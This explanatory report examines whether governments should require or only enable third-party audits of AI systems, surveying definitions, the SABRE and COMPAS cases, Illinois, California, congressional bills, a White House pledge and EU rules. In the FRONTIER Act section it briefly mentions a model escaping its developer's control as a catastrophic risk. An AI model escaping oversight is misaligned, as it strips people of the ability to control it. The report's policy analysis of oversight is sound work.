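# Whether governments should require third-party audits of AI systems or only enable them

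## What third-party AI audits are and what a government can do about them

In a third-party AI audit, an outsider with no stake in the result checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria. The system may be a tool that ranks job applicants, a platform's recommendation algorithm, or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Some auditors examine only the system's outputs, while others examine its data and internals, or the procedures of the company that built it.

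Governments can require third-party audits of AI systems or only enable them. A requirement legally obliges a company to undergo an audit. Enabling measures leave audits voluntary but make them easier and safer to carry out, for example by shielding researchers from lawsuits or paying for new testing methods. Unclear terms often confuse the debate over which to choose. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, called the practice poorly defined and warned that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has been audited.

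### First, second and third parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies checks of this kind by the checker's relation to the thing under review. An AI company's staff perform a first-party check when they test its model. A hospital that tests a diagnostic tool before buying it performs a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the tool. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control counts as first-party, and some regulators count as second-party because they act for consumers.

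Writers on AI define a third party differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit regimes across industries, describes a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, usually to apply standards set beforehand. One of its examples is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the EU, instead classifies an auditor hired by the developer as a second party and counts only a body with no contract with the developer as a third party.

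So a consultancy that a company pays to audit its hiring software could fall into any of the three classes, depending on the definition and on how much control the company keeps. A bill that calls for a "third-party audit" leaves most of this open unless it also specifies who picks and pays the auditor and who controls the report. Raji and colleagues take much the same view and advise looking at the particular arrangements instead of the label.

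### Audits, evaluations and their neighbours

An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or how it behaves, and it doesn't need a pass mark. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it completes.

An audit adds a benchmark to compare results against, which ISO/IEC expect the parties to agree on before the work starts. Suppose a hiring tool advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so women advance at 60% of the rate for men. An auditor who compares that figure with the 80% benchmark common in US employment testing has audited the tool and found that it falls below the benchmark.

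Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true. In 2022, for example, Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements, and the settlement provided for an outside reviewer to verify the company's quarterly compliance reports.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements, such as a certificate that a company's system for managing AI conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent to issue such statements. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

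Assurance is the widest term and covers all the work that gives others justified confidence in a system. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat the audit as one major part of assurance. For them, an audit examines a system's results, mostly after release, while assurance also covers how people built and ran the system. They tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The method involves interviewing the people responsible for a system, grading their work against a table of good practice and recommending repairs. They concede that other researchers use "audit" for much of this.

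Audits of frontier models also divide into those that produce facts and those that judge them. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts the dangerous-capability tests run by METR, an independent evaluator, as producing facts. He counts METR's review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic as judging them, since METR weighed evidence that the company had supplied. The two jobs may require quite different skills, and Buck finds it odd that so many writers merge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is one proposal that does so. If Buck is right, a licence to run tests would be poor evidence that an auditor can judge a company's overall case for safety.

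### Who sends the auditor

Most auditors with inside access have it because the company invited them, and the terms vary from audit to audit. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, contrasts two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced its wording. Pymetrics worked with academics who published their contract and budget. The company paid in advance, through a research grant to their university, and gave up the right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still complained of a conflict of interest.

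A government can limit a company's choice of auditor. Under the housing settlement, Meta could propose a reviewer, but the government had to consent. If it didn't, it could ask the court to choose someone else.

Academics, journalists and campaigners also test systems without permission and publish what they like. The Gender Shades study measured how often commercial face-analysis products misjudged people of different sex and skin tone, and its researchers credit it with pushing three suppliers to substantially narrow the gaps in their error rates. According to Bogen, such work earns the most public trust. It also tends to come after release and to miss problems that the outputs do not reveal.

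Researchers dispute whether uninvited work counts as an "audit". Raji and colleagues note that convention excludes it, though they think it has exposed some of the worst failures. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also reserves the word for reviews with formal access. But the term has roots outside accounting too. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues trace it to the "audit studies" that US government economists devised in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names and compare the replies. The method fails if the subject knows about it. A legal duty to hire an auditor produces accounting-style audits but does little for covert ones, which depend on whether testers can work without being sued.

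### What a state can do

The options run roughly from the least to the most forceful.

1. Do nothing. Companies buy audits when customers or investors want them, and may call almost any review an audit.
2. Protect researchers from legal risk. A safe harbour is a promise or law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. It asks of the company only that it hold back.
3. Guarantee access. The company must open data or systems to qualified outsiders, as large platforms must for researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act.
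4. Fund or accredit auditors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a voluntary code of ethics for the trade, with no duty on anyone to buy its services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill as it stood that July, describes a more official version: a state commission would write auditing standards and set the grounds for removing an auditor from the register.
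5. Require disclosure. The company must say whether it uses outside auditors, and may answer that it does not.
6. Require an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, an early example, demands an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.
7. Attach consequences to the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should face mandatory third-party testing and that the release of unsafe ones should be "blocked or reversed".
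8. Have the state test systems itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods open to a regulator inspecting a platform, from reading its code to running "sock-puppet" accounts that imitate users.

The last item has force only when the state can compel companies to cooperate. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute arranged to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but the companies took part by agreement and the terms were not disclosed. Bogen rates the arrangement as only moderately independent. Government testers also sometimes overlook important problems. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and Raji and colleagues credit the outside Gender Shades study with helping to change that.

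The line between enabling and requiring audits falls between disclosure rules and compulsory audits. A company that must disclose whether it uses auditors can still lawfully use none. Guaranteed access for auditors is harder to classify because it imposes a real duty on the company, often an unwelcome one, but doesn't oblige anyone to carry out an audit. An audit requirement makes an audit mandatory, but that audit may examine only one ratio, using whatever data the company provides.

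A government can both require and enable third-party audits, and a requirement probably has to include some enabling measures to work. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from organic food labelling to nursing homes. Every scheme gave auditors some way to get confidential information, and nearly all had specific rules on what to check. Enabling measures such as a safe harbour or a research fund can work without a requirement. Anthropic's 2026 policy proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, combines a duty to engage an independent evaluator with measures to increase the supply of evaluators.

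### The airline booking system

Disputes about rigged algorithms predate the internet. American Airlines launched its computer reservation system, SABRE, in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines, and American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight listed. According to Sandvig and colleagues, a group inside the company practised what it called "screen science", choosing ranking rules that favoured American's own flights.

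*United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, illustrates such bias with a hypothetical customer and United's system, a rival to American's. The customer wants to leave Denver for New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has one at 12:25. If the software adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, United's is listed first. The screen held only eight flights, so a few such adjustments could push a convenient flight onto a second page that the travel agent might never open. Agencies with 43% of US travel-agency revenue used American's system, and the court thought the bias was worth millions of dollars to the airlines that practised it.

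Travel agents and rival airlines noticed the pattern and complained. At the request of Congress, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, began an investigation with the Justice Department in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. In 1984 the Board banned biased displays, with an exception for some foreign airlines, and gave anyone the right to request the ranking criteria and their weights. The Transportation Department, which inherited the rules, wrote in the Federal Register (2004) that they had applied for twenty years.

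The California committee's analysis attributes the discovery to "an audit", but Sandvig and colleagues, its source, attribute it to the people who used the screens. The government then investigated with its own staff and legal powers. It banned the conduct and created a right of access to the ranking rules, so that anyone with suspicions could check them.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, tested it, though its maker, Northpointe, had not invited them to and no law required a test. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a records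 request to the sheriff. The reporters kept only the pretrial cases, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They compared errors for 7,214 people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
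| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A separate analysis that controlled for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to receive one on the separate score for violent crime. Secondary accounts misstate these results. The California committee's analysis, for example, says COMPAS predicted a 77% higher likelihood of recidivism for Black people. This applies the violent-crime figure to general reoffending, and it mistakes a difference in the chance of getting a higher score for a difference in predicted reoffending.

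The study helped spur research on algorithmic fairness, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts, but it also drew heavy criticism, including from researchers who thought its statistics were faulty. The table shows part of the dispute. The first two rows look like bias against Black defendants, while in the third a worrying score means about the same for both groups. In ProPublica's sample, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when such rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all three rows at once, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters. The reporters had no agreed criterion to apply, whereas an audit against a criterion fixed in advance would have had that decision built in, whether or not it was a good one.

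Northpointe rejected the findings. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the company disclosed the basics of its formula, including that it drew on education and employment, but declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary. Florida's records law gave the reporters access to the sheriff's files but no way to make Northpointe explain how it arrived at a score.

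## Which laws require audits and which only make room for auditors

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a third-party audit of a frontier developer. Illinois is the first state to require one, starting in 2028. California, where most of those developers are based, regulates auditors but doesn't require companies to hire one. Several bills in Congress would go further than either state, and the White House has collected voluntary promises. In the EU, an outside body must check some AI systems before sale, though most companies may check their own. Two narrower rules, New York City's on hiring tools and the EU's on large platforms, have already led to audits.

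### Illinois

The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), had sponsors from both parties and passed the state House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the third state law to put transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the only one of the three to require an audit. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws otherwise very similar in scope and substance.

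The audit duty falls on frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models in-house, and the developer must update it every year. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model.

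Each year an independent third party audits the company's compliance. If a company promises in its framework that staff will test every new model for help with making biological weapons, and that a named committee will read the results before release, the auditor would check whether staff ran the tests and the committee met. The company could probably still pass if the tests were too easy, as long as the framework promised nothing harder. Some summaries of the law obscure this limit. DLA Piper refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits". Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini describe a check on compliance.

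The developer hires its own auditor. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, the Act sets rules on the auditor's access and on how the company reports, keeps and publishes the results. The Act also exempts specified information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so the state could refuse a records request like ProPublica's for that information.

Only the state Attorney General can enforce the Act, so an injured member of the public can't sue under it. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For the smallest company with an audit duty, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest. The penalties are for violating the Act, so a bad audit presumably matters to the Attorney General mainly as evidence of a violation.

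Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't start until January 1, 2028. Until then, developers in Illinois, like those in California, have no duty to undergo an audit.

### California's two laws on auditors

California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and set procedures for suspending or removing it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

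The enacted text of SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. A company that does hire one gains little from the state. If someone later sues over harm caused by its system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

Earlier drafts offered companies much more. In one, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used a certificate as an affirmative defence to defeat a claim for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overcome with evidence. The final law includes neither the defence nor the presumption.

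The enacted law also omits the state commission that was still in the bill in July 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceed them. The law instead gives a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, which will draw on existing standards and consult working groups. Those groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

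Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it need not include findings about any particular company. So a developer could hire an IVO, receive a damning assessment and keep it private, unless some other law required disclosure. In a press release, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, accurately calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" but also credits it with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations".

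AB 1405 imposes firmer duties, but they fall on auditors. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

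That definition is wider than the one in an earlier draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the earlier version as covering only audits that a state statute required. California has few such statutes, so the registry would have governed few audits. The enacted definition also covers audits that companies choose to buy, provided they concern compliance with state law.

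California law already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a consultancy that checks whether one of them does so would probably be conducting a covered audit. An evaluator that measures how well a model can hack probably would not be, because it tests the model's abilities and not the company's controls. An academic who sends fictitious résumés to a hiring tool also seems not to be covered, since the academic sees only outputs. But the law does not expressly exempt researchers or journalists, and a court or the agency may have to decide whether their work is covered.

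Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- They may not review systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run.
- They may not assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
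- Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

An earlier draft would also have stopped an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets an auditor start negotiating for a job there once the work is over. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

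At the end of a covered audit, the auditor gives the company a signed report. It covers the audit's scope and results, any suggested fixes, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also disclose the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. Outsiders need that disclosure to tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, but the law guarantees the report only to the company.

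Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 imposes no penalty on a company for poor audit results.

### Audit clauses that state legislatures dropped

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier developers, would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, also lost an audit clause before it became law.

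California's SB 53 kept a rule that large frontier developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU's AI Act as rules under which developers mostly assess and document their own risks. Illinois largely copied the text of the two state laws but restored the audit requirement that both had dropped.

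California requires one kind of AI audit. SB 1119 provides for child-safety audits of companion chatbots, which are built to act as a user's friend or partner. The state leaves audits voluntary for models that might help someone attack a power grid.

More state measures are likely. A provision on AI audits is pending in Massachusetts, and a new California proposal, the ASSURE Act, appeared in December 2026. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and called California's two laws a first step toward future requirements. On that view, a registry helps the state prepare for such requirements, but neither law commits the state to adopting them.

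### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered a federal audit requirement since at least June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, permanent. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, CAISI would also have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029.

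Unlike California's scheme, the draft would have required verification of the most powerful models. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the draft, describes IVOs that monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If an IVO judged a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

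#### The original FRONTIER Act

In July the same two representatives put forward a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size. Both would apply only to companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
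| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that the Illinois law would not. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on training models. The FRONTIER Act would require an audit, but the Illinois law would not because the company's revenue is below $500 million.

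The bill's compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The developer hires a third party to check whether it has followed its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, though the developer pays for the audit. The developer must then publish a redacted report and send it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who ask to take part, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

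An IVO would have the much harder job of assessing whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An IVO might therefore have to weigh a model's value to medical research against the chance that it helps someone start an epidemic. A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit, but it should not be able to pass this assessment.

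Under the bill, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its proposed tests, how it would keep them up to date and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would then face the difficulty of telling from a written plan whether an applicant can both produce evidence and judge it, two jobs that Buck separates.

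An IVO could also lose its licence if the models it verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO with doubts would therefore have a strong reason to put them in writing. It might also have a reason to recommend more repairs than a model needs.

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The maximum penalty for violating the audit and IVO duties is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went 30 days without a required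 audit could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among the bill's targets. If Congress had passed the bill quickly, Illinois's audit requirement might have disappeared before any company had to comply. The bill, H.R. 9925, is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

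#### The three bills of late 2026

By early December Congress had three newer proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer's drafts. They differ on who does the testing and what happens before release.

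Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps independent verification organizations (IVOs) and is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original bill, had not signed on to the revised version.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also relies on IVOs for testing. It adds a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A poor assessment could therefore delay a release without anyone first having to prove an emergency.

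The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

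Under SAFE AI, the state would do the testing, so a supporter of compulsory testing could reasonably favour the bill and still oppose compulsory third-party audits. The bill would give private auditors a smaller role than either of its rivals do.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill among members of Congress, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first, and the developer could challenge it afterwards.

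Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's call in June for the power to block or reverse unsafe releases, because a court case may take longer than a release. Anthropic called the wording that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

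### The White House deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump in September, agreeing to hire an external safety auditor by December 31, 2026. This is the nearest deadline for auditing frontier developers in the United States, more than a year before the Illinois duty begins.

The commitment doesn't legally bind the developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. For third-party evaluation, the commitment sets out only broad requirements and calls for an independent board committee to review each company's internal progress reports.

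The September text had no dates. Company leaders agreed on them on December 3 with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still described the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised:

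- By December 31, 2026, to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

As Stan points out, the pledge sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep it by signing a contract on the last day of the year, and the public would learn little about what the auditor may see or whether anyone else will read the findings. Still, the pledge covers six of the most important companies in the field, and it comes sooner than any audit a US legislature has ordered for them.

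### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires companies to carry out a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk AI system. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, which is a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants can therefore declare its own conformity in the EU, while an employer in New York City needs an independent bias audit to use a similar tool.

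Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, face a stricter rule. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards. Otherwise, it can't put the system on the market without a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can see the data used to train and test the system. It can demand access to the model itself, including its parameters, only when other means of checking have failed.

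AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, goes through the assessments those laws require, many of which also involve a notified body. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company whose model poses "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must evaluate the model and reduce the risk, but the Act does not expressly require an outside evaluator. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Its signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such models.

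The commitment has two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. It can also go ahead without one if it has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. The second exception allows for a shortage of auditors, which Illinois and California addressed by setting later dates instead.

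The code also contains an enabling measure. After releasing a model, signatories are to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it for research into systemic risk, and are not to retaliate legally against evaluators who act in good faith. This amounts to a safe harbour, but only for evaluators the company has admitted.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but companies with models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act but must show compliance another way. Accepting external evaluation by signing the code is therefore voluntary, but if a signatory later abandons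 it, a regulator could count that against the company when deciding whether it has met its legal duties.

Britain has taken only enabling measures. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government aims to build up an auditing profession over several years, but the roadmap does not make audits mandatory or require auditors to register.

### The audit terms compared

The main measures that specify an outside check differ most in what happens after a bad result. An EU notified body can keep a system off the market by withholding a certificate. An IVO under the original FRONTIER Act could start a process that ends in a government order. Under most of the other measures, the company receives the findings and decides what to do, until a regulator or court intervenes.

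| Measure and status | Who must act | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | Compliance | The developer, and others under the Act's reporting and publication rules | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the Act |
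| California SB 813 (law; criteria by 2028) | The state agency, and auditors that want IVO status | The company, if it wants an IVO | Risks of an AI system or model | The company; no duty to publish | Nothing automatic; the audit may be relevant in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 (law; registry by 2029) | Auditors | The company | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company | The auditor suggests repairs |
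| Original FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large frontier developers | The developer | Compliance with the developer's framework | Regulators in full or in part; the public in redacted form | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, if the company broke the Act |
| Original FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Very large frontier developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | The developer and the regulator | Referral within 72 hours if the risk is imminent, then a possible suspension |
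| White House joint commitment (voluntary; hire by December 31, 2026) | Six companies | The company | Model safety, in broad terms | No public report promised in the list of deadlines | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, notified body (law; from December 2027) | Providers of biometric systems that have not fully applied recognised standards | Usually the provider | Quality management and technical documentation | The provider and the authorities | No certificate, so no sale |
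| EU code of practice (voluntary; in use since August 2025) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The developer | Systemic risks of the model | The developer and the EU's AI Office | The developer must weigh it before release; the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |

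## The case for requiring audits

Supporters of an audit requirement complain that AI companies judge the safety of their own products and that much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Both are reasons for outside inspection, whether it is mandatory or voluntary. To justify requiring it, supporters add that careful companies need protection from careless rivals, and that the companies most in need of an audit are the least likely to ask for one.

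### Companies that check their own work

A frontier developer chooses the safety tests for its own model, runs them, decides how bad a result must be to delay the release, and earns money from the release. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies test their own products in this way has a poor record in other industries. They add that published reports in AI rarely contain enough detail for an outsider to tell exactly how the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. If a developer reports only that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a weapon, for example, a reader can't tell whether the testers rephrased each request once or a thousand times.

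People inside the industry largely agree. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, says of how AI companies work with outside experts, "They kind of write their own rules" (quoted in Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses almost the same words about frontier laboratories in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called the company's own testing policy insufficient because it relied on the decisions of a single private company.

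This is a good argument for an outside check, but a company that voluntarily hires a demanding evaluator already has one. A legal duty doesn't remove the conflict of interest either if the developer hires its own auditor, as in Illinois.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

California and New York rely mainly on publication. Brundage and colleagues think publication isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A full account of how a company guards its model's weights would help a thief, and the complete results of a test on biological weapons might help someone build one.

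Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into their systems to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive for even those auditors to read. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version.

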